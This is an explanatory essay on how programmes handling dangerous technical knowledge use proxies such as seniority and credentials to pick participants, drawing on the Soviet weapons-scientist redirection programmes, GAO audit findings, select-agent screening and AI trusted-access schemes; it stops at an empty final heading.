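# Proxy eligibility criteria for technical collaboration on dangerous capabilities

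## What is a proxy eligibility criterion, and why do programmes use one?

A proxy eligibility criterion is an observable trait, such as a person's rank, degree or employer, that a programme uses to decide who may take part because it cannot observe the trait that matters. Programmes that handle dangerous technical knowledge rely heavily on such criteria, and the same criterion can be a proxy for opposite traits. In the mid-1990s, two international science centres, in Moscow and Kyiv, began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. The centres took seniority as a sign that a scientist was dangerous enough to be worth engaging, whereas a laboratory that stores deadly pathogens, or a company deciding who may use a powerful AI model, takes an established scientific career as a sign that someone is safe enough to let in.

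The knowledge at stake gives its holder a dangerous capability, meaning the ability to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make a pathogen more harmful, or break into computer systems that other people depend on. AI models that help with these tasks are also a source of dangerous capability. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its cybersecurity scheme, that attackers may want the same tools as defenders.

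### Two kinds of programme

A programme's target property is the trait that it cannot observe. This was dangerous expertise for the science centres and is trustworthiness for a pathogen laboratory.

A redirection programme seeks out people with dangerous expertise to give them peaceful work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress, described the reasoning behind the science centres in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Many Soviet weapons scientists lost pay or state jobs after 1991, and Western governments feared that some would sell what they knew to terrorists or to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The US State Department therefore favoured projects staffed mostly by "senior weapons scientists", its category for the people of greatest proliferation concern.

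An access programme makes dangerous materials, knowledge or tools available to people its operators judge trustworthy. US rules create one for "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as severe threats to health or agriculture. AI companies run others, called trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions in a sensitive field.

Access programmes seldom state an explicit rule about rank. The clearest example of such a rule comes from outside weapons research. According to *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, the US National Institutes of Health accepts applications for controlled human genomic data only from permanent employees at about the level of a professor, or from senior researchers. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows may work with the data under an eligible user but may not apply. More often, programmes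 check for things that tend to come with seniority. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests that developers of riskier tools look at an applicant's publications, conference record and institution. A first-year student may fail these checks, which a professor would pass easily.

### Capability, willingness and opportunity

The two readings of seniority look less contradictory once the risk that a person poses is split into parts. Defence analysts have long used the rule that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough (2016), in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Security practitioners often add a third factor; the trade publication SecurityWeek describes a "Threat Triangle" of capability, opportunity and intent.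 Applied to a single person, capability is what they could do with their knowledge, willingness is whether they would misuse it, and opportunity is whether they have the materials, tools, time and contacts to act. In symbols:

risk = C × W × O

Multiplying the factors captures a useful point, that risk falls to almost nothing when any one of them does. However, nobody has a scale for measuring them, and Singer was writing about military powers in the Cold War, not job applicants.

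It also shows why the two kinds of programme want different people. A redirection programme takes a scientist's capability as it finds it and tries to lower willingness by paying a salary. If opportunity stays the same, the reduction in risk is

C × O × (W before − W after)

and so, for a given fall in willingness, the programme does most good by hiring the most capable. An access programme does the reverse. It hands people capability, or opportunity, or both, and the risk that it adds is

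W × (C × O after − C × O before)

so a great deal hangs on willingness. Seniority is plausible evidence of capability in either setting. An access programme must also treat it as evidence of low willingness, and that is a separate inference which needs its own support. A career spent working with anthrax makes a person more capable, whatever it does to their character.

The table sets out what programme staff hope to learn from the common proxies.

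| Proxy criterion | In a redirection programme | In an access programme |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | High capability | Low willingness; a person who answers for the conduct of others |
| Degree or publications | High capability | Low willingness, because the person has a legitimate reason to want access |
| Employer | High capability, if the employer did weapons work | Low willingness; less opportunity for misuse, because colleagues and managers are nearby |
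| Nationality | Capability, by pointing to the state programme that trained the person | Willingness, through loyalty to a hostile state or pressure from one |
| Declared experience | High capability | Competence, and a plausible reason to want access |
| Clean record | Low willingness to deal with countries of concern | Low willingness to break rules or do harm |

Several entries combine two inferences. NIH requires eligible researchers to oversee staff directly and to answer for compliance with the terms of access, so rank there identifies someone the institution can hold responsible, but not necessarily someone honest. Nationality and criminal record are blunter criteria. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, lists the people the law bars from working with select agents.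 They include anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and nationals of countries that have repeatedly supported international terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents. Neither rule requires a judgement about the individual's present intentions.

Opportunity gets little attention in the table because programmes mostly control it by other means, such as locks, supervision and limits on what a user may take away.

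### From declaration to verification

Someone still has to establish that an applicant meets the criterion. The weakest evidence is self-declaration, in which the applicant states that they meet it. In certification, an employer or a government formally states that the applicant meets it. In verification, someone checks the claim against evidence that neither the applicant nor the certifier controls. A full process includes all three steps, but many stop before verification.

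Sometimes the criteria in a single application differ in how directly they are checked. The select agent rules exclude current users of illegal drugs as well as people with serious convictions. The FBI checks for convictions by searching federal databases with the applicant's fingerprints. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that screening for current drug use relied on a question on the application form, with no mandatory test. An applicant who lied about a conviction was therefore more likely to be discovered than one who lied about recent drug use.

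OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also begins with a declaration that the applicant's answers are accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. OpenAI requires a verifiable identity and affiliation too, and may require further documents. A false answer breaches the contract, which gives OpenAI grounds to withdraw access once it learns of the lie. This may deter some applicants from lying, but does not by itself reveal a lie.

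The science centres relied on certification. Scientists sent their proposals through their institutes to their own governments, which certified their weapons expertise. GAO found that the State Department could not independently verify this expertise. The governments had some stake in certifying applicants, since approved projects brought foreign money into their countries' research institutes. NIH uses a milder form of certification, in which an official at the applicant's institution must co-sign each request.

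Redirection programmes can accept claims about their results, as well as about their participants, without checking them. The US Energy Department credited a related scheme it ran with helping to create 2,790 long-term jobs for former weapons scientists, but GAO found that the department had relied on "good-faith" reports from companies and institutes without checking that the jobs existed.

Proposals for AI tools call for stronger verification as the danger rises. For the riskiest biological tools, Carter and Butchello suggest examining grant documents and contacting a second person at the applicant's institution who knows the project. This is better evidence than the applicant's word, though a colleague is not fully independent of the applicant or the employer. Even thorough verification confirms only the proxy. A fingerprint check can establish that a microbiologist has no criminal record,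 but not what they will do in the future.

Even an honest process can therefore make two kinds of error. A false inclusion is accepting someone who meets the proxy but lacks the target property, and a false exclusion is rejecting someone who has the property but fails the proxy. For example, a redirection programme that recruits by job title makes a false inclusion when it pays a department head who spent his career on budgets and could not build a weapon. It makes a false exclusion when it passes over the technician who ran the production equipment for twenty years.

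The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the US Army's infectious disease institute, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, his case shows how an insider with every outward mark of legitimacy could be a false inclusion in an access programme. A false exclusion would be a careful virologist at a new institute in a poor country, whom a reviewer rejects because the institute is unfamiliar. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often disadvantage such researchers.

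Which error is worse depends on the kind of programme. Paying the harmless department head wastes a grant, while missing the technician leaves the original danger in place. In an access programme, a single false inclusion can kill people, while a false exclusion ends a career or stops a useful piece of research. Access programmes therefore have a reason to be strict. But the base rate of dangerous applicants, meaning their share of the population before any screening, is probably very small, and the National Research Council points out that a screen sensitive enough to catch them will also reject good candidates.

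### Why programmes settle for proxies

The most basic reason is that no reliable test of intent exists. After the FBI named Ivins, the US government asked NSABB how to improve the reliability of people with access to select agents. The board listed desirable characteristics, including emotional stability, a good attitude to safety rules and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. It found some exceedingly hard to measure objectively, and could not tell whether the characteristics were suitable "surrogates" for posing no threat. Psychological tests could detect major mental illness, but identifying a person with malevolent intent appeared "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". The board feared that heavier screening would drive researchers out of the field, so it had a motive to emphasise the tests' weaknesses.

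The National Research Council reached a similar view from the psychological literature. Integrity tests, the honesty questionnaires some employers give applicants, predict theft and other misconduct at work, but no studies had linked their results to the betrayals that matter for national security. Clinical personality tests have a further problem. Research on imprisoned terrorists has found mental illness to be no more common among them than in the general population, so even a perfect test of mental health would give a laboratory only another proxy.

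Secrecy makes capability hard to examine, even though capability ought to be easier to examine than intent. A weapons scientist can hardly prove his expertise to a foreign official without describing weapons work, which his government has good reason to forbid. The secrecy around the Soviet programmes also kept some scientists out of reach. GAO reported that by 2001 four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence had sent no proposals to the science centre in Moscow, so the State Department had no access to their scientists. Estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed ranged from 30,000 to 75,000.

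Privacy concerns also limit which criteria a programme can use. NSABB noted that state and local law may prohibit employers from using credit checks, and that most universities were not equipped to handle the legal and privacy problems of psychological testing. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

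Fuller checks also take money and time. A US security clearance covers far more of a person's life than a database search does, but NSABB judged clearances expensive and observed that they typically take months. Academic developers of AI tools have even smaller budgets. Carter and Butchello expect that some would struggle to maintain even a simple registration process, with a confirmed email address and an affiliation check, as staff come and go.

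Proxies also appeal to administrators because they give yes-or-no answers. Financial trouble might indicate how exposed a person is to bribery, and both NSABB and the National Research Council considered adding credit history to the select agent screening. Both decided against it, largely because nobody could say how much debt should disqualify a person. A normal level of debt for a graduate student with heavy loans is different from that for a tenured professor, and the screening process left no room for discretion. Nationality and criminal convictions require no such judgement, so officials can apply them to everyone in the same way and defend the result. This advantage does not depend on how closely either trait tracks the risk.

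Better funding can ease only some of these obstacles. It can pay for more checks, but it will not produce a test of intent. When an order resembles the genetic sequence of a pathogen or toxin, companies that make synthetic DNA to order often ask for documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that these checks go further than what they propose for even the riskiest biological AI tools.

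## How did programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists decide who could take part?

Programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists chose people mainly for their past weapons experience, and largely accepted what the scientists' institutes and governments said about that experience. The US backed two such programmes with rather different rules: the science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, and the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), the Energy Department scheme whose job figures GAO doubted.

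### The fear of 1991–92

The Soviet government had paid for nearly all of the country's science, so its collapse left the weapons institutes without most of their income. According to the National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996), many institutes by then received only 25 to 50% of their 1980 budgets from the state, and salaries often arrived months late. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. Arzamas-16, the institute that designed the first Soviet nuclear bomb, reported that its state funding was about a quarter of the pre-1991 level. At the Ioffe physics institute in St Petersburg, salaries rose from 25% of spending in 1991 to 65% in 1995, while research and equipment fell from 40–50% to 5–7%, so even scientists who kept their jobs might have had little work to do.

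Western governments feared a "brain drain" of weapons scientists to rogue states (Alessi and Lehman, 1998, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*). Germany proposed an international fund for the scientists in 1991. In November 1992, the US, Russia, the European Community and Japan signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Some members of the Russian parliament thought that diplomatic status would let the centre's foreign staff spy, and that the centre's audit rights would let outsiders into highly sensitive sites. Members were still arguing when President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993, and the centre opened in March 1994 under a temporary protocol. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), in Kyiv, began funding projects in 1995.

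The Energy Department launched IPP, originally called the Industrial Partnering Program, in 1994 with a more commercial purpose. It was meant to supplement weapons scientists' salaries in the short term and eventually help American companies turn the scientists' research into products and permanent jobs.

### How a science centre proposal became a grant

To apply to a science centre, a team of scientists wrote a proposal for civilian research, naming the people who would work on it, and sent it through their institute to their national government. The government could stop the project. If it approved the project, it also certified the expertise of the senior weapons scientists on the team. The proposal then went to the centre's secretariat, which confirmed that it contained a work plan and the other required information and passed it to the countries that funded the grants.

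Each of these countries chose its own projects. The State Department led the American selection, which involved three reviews. The US was the only funder that examined every proposal at both centres, about 1,000 a year according to GAO in 2001.

Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments carried out the policy review. They looked for conflicts with US policy, such as work with institutes in Belarus, where the US had human rights concerns, or with institutes that were helping Iranian scientists in sensitive fields. They also checked whether another US programme was already working with the same institute or scientist. They relied mostly on what they happened to know about the people and places involved.

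For the science review, advisers from the US national laboratories sent each proposal to two or three American specialists in the field, who commented on the research and on what they knew of the scientists behind it. Their comments on the scientists were the closest the process came to outside evidence about an individual, although secret weapons work would seldom have left traces that an American colleague could recognise. The reviewers also recommended rejecting a project if fewer than half of its scientists were former senior weapons scientists, though the US sometimes shared the cost of such projects with other donors.

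In the proliferation review, officials considered whether the research itself could help someone build weapons. For example, they turned down a proposed rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Biology proposals were more difficult to judge, since offensive and defensive research are often hard to tell apart. Officials also weighed the risk that a grant would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have cut back its research.

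Passing all three reviews did not guarantee money. Before the Moscow centre's board meeting of March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met its criteria, but it had funds for only 31. It chose those with the most senior scientists, the strongest science or the involvement of an institute that particularly worried it. Seniority therefore counted twice, first as a threshold and then in ranking the proposals that met it. This gave institutes good reason to describe as many of their staff as possible as senior.

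The funders' representatives on the centre's board then jointly approved the grants, and centre staff worked out a detailed agreement with each team. The centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts and limited the institute's overheads to 10% of the project's cost. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

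### Why seniority?

The founding documents did not call for senior people. The *ISTC Fact Sheet*, which dates from the planning stage in 1992, refers to "weapons scientists and engineers" in general. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) explains that the centre left each funding country to set its own minimum share of weapons scientists. At that time the US required 60% of a project's personnel to have weapons-related experience, under a rule called "Purity of Objective Criteria". By 2001 it required half the team to be *senior* weapons scientists. If both descriptions are exact, the US had lowered the required share but narrowed the group that counted towards it. Whether this made the rule stricter depends on how many of the experienced people were senior, which neither source reports.

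State Department officials told GAO that the programmes preferred senior scientists because their expertise posed a more serious proliferation threat than that of junior scientists or technicians. This argument from capability applies to any redirection programme. Limited funding also favoured this preference. By the end of 2000 the US had employed about 9,700 senior scientists through the centres, between an eighth and a third of the estimated total, and it could hardly have extended the offer to the thousands of junior staff and technicians whom the estimates left out.

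There may have been another reason to favour established scientists. The National Research Council committee thought that demoralisation, as well as poverty, might make scientists open to offers from unfriendly governments, and that an international grant could restore some of the recognition they had lost. Scientists who had been prominent in the Soviet system presumably had the most recognition to lose. However, the committee did not use this to argue for a seniority rule, and the only reason the State Department gave was expertise.

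"Senior" was a loose label. GAO describes the group as highly trained and distinguishes it from less experienced scientists and technicians, but the certificate was also supposed to confirm that the listed scientists had "sufficient expertise to pose a proliferation risk". The State Department was therefore asking a foreign government to judge how dangerous its own scientists were, which was what the programme needed to know. The rule did not address whether senior people were also the most likely to spread their knowledge.

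Scientists could qualify without giving up weapons work. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on them, out of a possible 220. The project agreements allowed participants to continue other research for their institutes, which in Russia included research on nuclear weapons. Centre officials told the National Research Council that they aimed to reduce the risk that weapons research would spread, and had never aimed to end it in the scientists' own countries. The council's committee regarded part-time support as desirable because even that encouraged openness and collaboration with foreigners.

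### The rules of IPP

IPP projects started from the American end. A US national laboratory wrote the proposal, although the idea might come from an American company or a foreign institute. By 2007 the department supported only projects with an American company as a partner, which had to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) sets out how the laboratory's project manager listed the intended participants and placed each of them in one of three categories:

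- **Category I:** direct experience in the research, development, design, production or testing of weapons of mass destruction.
- **Category II:** indirect experience, in underlying technologies that could be useful for such weapons.
- **Category III:** no relevant experience.

The Energy Department required a "preponderance" of each project's staff to belong to the first two categories on the strength of work done before 1991. It defined preponderance as 60% "as a bare minimum" and added that two-thirds would be better. Rank made no difference, so a technician who had helped to make warheads counted as much as the chief designer. So did someone who had worked only on a related technology.

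The 1991 cut-off tied the programme to the Soviet weapons effort, but it was a crude way to identify dangerous knowledge. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and a physicist who joined a weapons laboratory in 1995 could have learned a great deal by 2005 without counting towards the 60%. Officials at the American laboratories disagreed about such people. Argonne's representative thought it reasonable to question the inclusion of anyone born in the mid-1960s or later. Senior officials at Lawrence Livermore would have included scientists of any age, whatever their experience, arguing that one generation can pass weapons expertise to the next. Knowledge does spread this way, but taken literally the argument would make almost anyone at a weapons institute eligible.

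Congress had already tightened the rules for money available after the 1999 fiscal year. The department could not use it to supplement the income of scientists and engineers who had never worked directly on weapons of mass destruction or missiles to deliver them. It also could not supplement the income of those currently working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles for them, but the ban on current weapons work did not mention nuclear weapons. Read literally, the law was stricter than the department's own guidance, which allowed up to 40% of a team to have no relevant experience and accepted indirect experience from the rest. The department also could not fund anyone the Energy Secretary found to have had scientific or business contacts about such weapons with a country of proliferation concern.

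To be paid, a participant then had to declare whether he had weapons experience and, if so, what kind. The director of his institute certified the declaration first, and then the government ministry that oversaw the institute did so. The declaration went to the organisation that handled his payment, which was the Moscow centre, the Kyiv centre or the US Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF), based in Virginia. The department sent its payments through these organisations to avoid foreign taxes.

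The declarations used numbered codes, which GAO reproduces in an appendix. The Moscow centre and CRDF had almost identical lists, with sections for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for missiles and missile defence, and for a few other military technologies such as powerful lasers. Each section had separate codes for broad areas of work, such as general knowledge of a weapon's design or the production of its materials. The Kyiv centre's list was much coarser, with one code for each type of weapon of mass destruction, but it was the only list with a code for people who had no weapons background. None of the lists recorded how long a person had done the work, how well or at what level. Officials could use the codes to see what field someone had worked in and to spot gaps in a programme's coverage, but the codes were a poor measure of what that person could do alone.

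The laboratories' lists and the participants' declarations could also be hard to compare. Some laboratories used the Energy Department's three categories in their proposals, some used the payment organisations' codes and some used both.

### Ten stages of review

Energy Department officials told GAO that every IPP project went through at least eight, and sometimes ten, stages of review to assess the participants' weapons experience. In order, these were:

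1. The project's lead investigator at the US national laboratory assessed the participants.
2. Representatives and technical committees of the Inter-Laboratory Board, which coordinated the laboratories' work, assessed them again.
3. The board's chairperson reviewed the project.
4. The Energy Department made a preliminary review.
5. Other US agencies, including the State and Defense Departments, gave their views.
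6. The Energy Department approved and certified the project.
7. The payment organisation validated the participants' backgrounds.
8. The Energy Department made a second review before work began.
9. For projects longer than a year, the department reviewed progress before it released the next year's money.
10. The Defense Contract Audit Agency audited a selection of projects.

Most of the stages in this process added another reader without adding evidence about the participants. The Russian government refused to supply résumés for scientists on projects paid through the Moscow centre. Three officials from the American laboratories said that Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their backgrounds, so they judged by personal acquaintance and anecdote. The seventh stage, validation, involved little checking. CRDF did not regard checking weapons backgrounds as part of its contract,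 and the Moscow centre relied on the institute's certificate. The Kyiv centre went slightly further by interviewing a sample of participants during annual project reviews to confirm their experience.

In its reply to GAO, the Energy Department agreed that it needed to document the reviews better, but said it would keep using the informed judgement of laboratory experts, especially those with direct access to foreign institutes and staff. This was reasonable, since an American weapons physicist who had worked beside a Russian one for several years might well have known more about his abilities than any form could record. But this approach could not have worked for everyone on a project. Department officials said they usually checked only the key scientists and a few of the people working with them, while the 60% rule applied to the whole team.

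### What host-government consent gave away

The agreements that set up the science centres required the host government to consent to each project. Given the objections in the Russian parliament, the Moscow centre probably could not have opened without this rule. But the rule let Russia and the other host governments control which scientists the Americans could consider.

State Department and centre officials said that governments approved most proposals, but this is limited reassurance because an institute that expected a refusal, or had orders to stay away, would not have applied. The four biological institutes under the Russian Defence Ministry had sent the Moscow centre no proposals by 2001, so no count of rejections would have included them. GAO considered their absence a potential concern because Russia's intentions for its inherited biological weapons capability remained unclear. Their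 scientists may have been exactly the senior specialists the programme wanted, but the programme could use its seniority rule only to rank applicants.

According to the National Research Council, 63% of the scientific and engineering experts on the Moscow centre's projects in 1995 had a background in nuclear weapons and only 4% in biological weapons. Much of that gap may reflect the size of the Soviet nuclear complex, so the figures do not show how many biologists the consent rule kept out.

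The project agreements also limited inspections once a grant had begun. Centre staff and auditors had to give an institute 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit and could examine only the project's own records. US officials acknowledged that the notice gave scientists time to hide any failures to comply.

The National Research Council committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It concluded that centre staff, Russia's internal screening and the funders' own reviews together ensured that projects met the requirements on weapons scientists. Although the committee saw the programme closely, its members could not check a scientist's secret career either, and they counted the Russian screening as one of the safeguards.

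IPP was not based on an agreement between governments, and American laboratories drafted its proposals. The foreign ministry or agency in charge of an institute still had to certify its scientists' declarations before the scientists received any money. By 2007, CRDF officials said that the Russian and Ukrainian governments were increasingly resisting the declarations.

### What became of the programmes

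As Russia's economy recovered, the original case for paying its scientists weakened. The State Department began to "graduate" institutes from the science centre programme, using criteria such as whether they could pay salaries regularly and attract money from elsewhere. The Energy Department had no such criteria, and GAO found that it was supporting 35 IPP projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help. A senior official of the Russian atomic energy agency said in July 2007 that the IPP programme was no longer relevant.

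The Energy Department responded to the changed circumstances by expanding the programme. It began assisting scientists in Iraq and Libya in 2004, and by late 2007 it called the programme Global Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. GAO urged the department to reassess whether the programme was still needed. The department replied that it had already done so and found the programme justified.

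The U.S. State Department also widened its scope. Its web page *Nonproliferation of WMD Expertise*, from January 2009 or earlier, announced that the science centre and related programmes had a new name and that Congress had given them a mandate to work outside the former Soviet Union. The page justified the work with reports that foreign officials were still approaching former Soviet scientists, and with a 2003 survey in which 20% of Russian scientists with weapons expertise said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq.

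Russia then left the Moscow centre. President Medvedev signed a decree in August 2010 confirming that the country intended to withdraw, and the centre closed its Moscow office in July 2015 and moved to Astana in Kazakhstan, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. In December 2015 the members signed a new agreement that extended the centre's work beyond the former Soviet Union and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in general. Over 76,000 scientists had received grants from the centre by the end of 2017, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*.

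The Kyiv centre has stayed in Ukraine but is losing American support. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), ordered US agencies to withdraw from it as soon as possible. The memorandum does not list the Astana centre. Four months earlier, American representatives had attended the Kyiv centre's board meeting, where the board approved $16.2 million in funding for 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*. The European Union still funds the Kyiv centre.

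The 2026 *Call for Joint Research Proposals* from ISTC in Astana, for projects linking Central Asia and the Caucasus with Japan, drops the old requirement for weapons experience. The leader of each national team needs a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and every team must include an early-career researcher, meaning a doctoral candidate or someone who earned a PhD within the past eight years. Host governments must still consent, but later in the process. ISTC's *User Manual* (2020) required a government's letter of concurrence before a proposal could be registered, whereas the 2026 call asks for it only after reviewers have drawn up a shortlist. ISTC expected to collect those letters in November 2026 and its board to choose the winners in December.

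## What did auditors find when they looked at the certified scientists?

GAO audited the science centres in 2001 and IPP in 2007. It could not establish in either audit how many of the scientists being paid had dangerous expertise. In the IPP projects with usable records, more than half of the participants had never claimed to have such expertise.

### The science centres in 2001

Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO visited nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and examined 35 projects that had received $7.4 million from the US. It found that the centres were following their own monitoring rules. Centre staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in confidence and compared timesheets with the financial reports. The Pentagon's Defense Contract Audit Agency carried out 84 audits for the State Department in 1999 and 2000. Technical specialists who could judge the research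 joined 44 of them.

Most of this effort went into checking that scientists did the civilian work the centres paid them for. The agency found that some had charged for the days budgeted in the project plan instead of the days they had worked, though many had probably worked longer than they claimed. At one Russian institute, some scientists on two projects could not show enough work for the time they had charged, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem. The auditors also checked that the weapons scientists on a project were the ones named in its plan, but they could not tell from this whether those people had ever worked on a weapon. The State Department's only evidence of that was the certificate from the scientist's government.

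The department also did not know what share of its target group it had reached, because estimates of the group's size varied so much that the share could have been 12% or 32%. In its reply to GAO, the department agreed that no reliable total existed, but said anecdotal evidence suggested that all the funders together had engaged about half the group. The centres counted about 21,000 senior scientists funded from all sources, so the department's guess implies a total of about 42,000. That is within the range of the estimates, but no better supported than other numbers in the range. All these calculations also depend on the certificates being accurate.

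IPP had a similar problem. According to GAO, in 2007 IPP still based its targets on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 at-risk experts, although the Energy Department had accepted in 2006 that the number was by then closer to 35,000.

The State Department also could not see what the scientists did when they were not working on the projects it funded. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000, nearly half worked on them for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 for 200 days or more. Auditors had access only to the projects' own records, so they could not confirm whether someone else was also paying a scientist for the same hours. The State Department replied that it would be impractical to track scientists outside the projects, and gave examples of how it kept in touch with current and past participants.

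GAO testified to the Senate in November 2001 that the US might never know whether its aid had reduced any scientist's desire to sell his skills. It added that aid without careful screening and monitoring could create new risks, because part-time participants often kept working at weapons institutes.

### The 2007 sample

GAO had told the Energy Department in 1999 to get better data on the backgrounds of IPP participants. When it began a new review in October 2006, it chose 207 of the programme's 929 projects, of which 180 were led by Russian institutes. The auditors favoured active and expensive projects and included all 50 that the department counted as contributing to commercial successes, so the sample was not random. They also interviewed officials from 22 institutes, 15 in Russia and seven in Ukraine. They did not expect Russia to admit them to the closed nuclear city of Sarov, so project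 managers from Sarov travelled to Nizhny Novgorod to meet them.

Only 97 of the 207 projects had usable records about individuals. Of the others, 42 had made no payments yet, 14 were inactive, and 54 either dated from before 2000, when the department did not collect lists of participants, or lacked reliable data. For the 97 projects, the auditors asked the American laboratories for each participant's name, date of birth, weapons experience and pay, and filled the gaps from the payment organisations' files. They then counted the people who had not declared any weapons experience.

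| Participants in the 97 projects | People | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,453 | $25.1 million |
| Claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 (54%) | $10.1 million (40%) |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 (15%) | $3.6 million (14%) |

People who claimed no weapons experience received about $2,900 on average, compared with about $5,000 for those who claimed some. The declared weapons scientists therefore probably did more of the work or earned higher rates, and the programme looks somewhat better targeted when measured by money paid than by number of people.

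Of the 97 projects, 58 also fell short of the department's 60% minimum for people with relevant experience. In a $1 million project to develop a high-power accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid had claimed no weapons experience. Some of the laboratory officials in charge did not know about the 60% minimum. Representatives of five laboratories told GAO that they aimed for 50%, the representative of Pacific Northwest aimed for 55%, and the one at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory knew of no minimum.

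The 972 younger participants were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed, so they could hardly have contributed to its weapons programmes. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said that IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO thought this was contrary to the programme's purpose and might prolong the proliferation risk at those institutes. The Energy Department replied that no rule excluded younger people and that projects sometimes needed them in order to succeed and so attract the older weapons scientists, a view GAO called naive.

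Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House committee that held a hearing on the audit, asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists*. His worry is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the young participants had no weapons experience. The US had wasted its money on them if they knew nothing about weapons, but if their institutes were teaching them weapons work, they were a proliferation concern that the 1991 cut-off did not cover. The audit did not establish which was true of the 972.

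### Why the reviews caught so little

IPP's eight to ten stages of review failed largely because each group of reviewers expected another to have the evidence. Senior representatives of five laboratories told GAO that they and their project managers had neither the time nor the means to check credentials, and considered this mainly the Energy Department's job. The department relied on the laboratories' judgement and on what participants declared when they applied for payment. Because Russia withheld résumés and the payment organisations checked little, most claims depended on the word of a director whose institute stood to gain from the project.

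None of the project files that GAO reviewed contained a written analysis of the participants' weapons backgrounds. Every file did contain a thorough assessment of export controls and compliance with US nonproliferation law, so the department knew how to document a review. Export-control specialists could analyse the detailed description of the technology in each proposal, but reviewers of the participants had little more than a list of names and categories.

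The list could be out of date by the time work began. One project to discover new biologically active compounds in Russia proposed 27 people and eventually paid 152. The auditors found neither an updated list nor any sign that the department had reviewed the additional people. For a project on straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, the department reviewed 18 people. CRDF later paid 24, only five of whom had been on the original list. CRDF said it relied on the laboratory that approved a staff change to tell the department.

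### Three disputed projects

An official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms under environmental stress was supporting former Soviet biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited the institute in July 2007, the Russian project leader said that neither he nor his institute had ever taken part in biological weapons research. The department cancelled the project on 31 July and wrote in its letter that a breach of the weapons-background requirement was "an extremely serious matter".

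A single conversation was enough to reverse the approval, which shows how little it had rested on. The case is weaker evidence about the scientists themselves, because the leader's denial was also a self-declaration, and he might have had reason to make it even if it was false. The Soviet Union ran a large covert biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, as GAO noted in 2001, while belonging to the treaty that banned such weapons. Even an honest project leader might not know the history of everyone on his team. Officials at the Institute of Biochemistry and Physiology of Microorganisms told GAO that the institute had never had a role in the Soviet programme, but that some of its scientists had come from institutes that did.

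In a second case, the Defense Contract Audit Agency reported in 2005 that 90% of the participants in a project to improve biological contamination detectors lacked weapons experience. Officials at Pacific Northwest, which ran the $492,739 project, said the agency "was just plain wrong". They and the Energy Department said the participants had been instructed not to discuss their weapons work. They believed the team was a proliferation risk, based on what they knew of the project leader and the institute.

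GAO objected that, according to the payment records, nothing had prevented the project's leader and other scientists from declaring their weapons backgrounds to CRDF. This weakens the laboratory's explanation but doesn't disprove it. A scientist might be willing to enter a code on a payment form but not to discuss the weapons work with a visiting American auditor. If so, GAO's interviews would have missed people identified on the forms.

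The Energy Department cancelled the third project, to develop a fuel combustion system in Ukraine, in November 2006, 18 months after its approval. The project had already cost about $76,000. The department had discovered that too few participants had weapons backgrounds, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency had found a conflict of interest between the main Ukrainian institute and the American partner company. State Department officials had questioned that institute's connection to weapons before the project began, but GAO found no evidence that their doubts had led to a closer check. The Energy Department replied that the weapons scientists were to come from other institutes on the project, and that the State Department had never opposed it.

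### The Energy Department's defence

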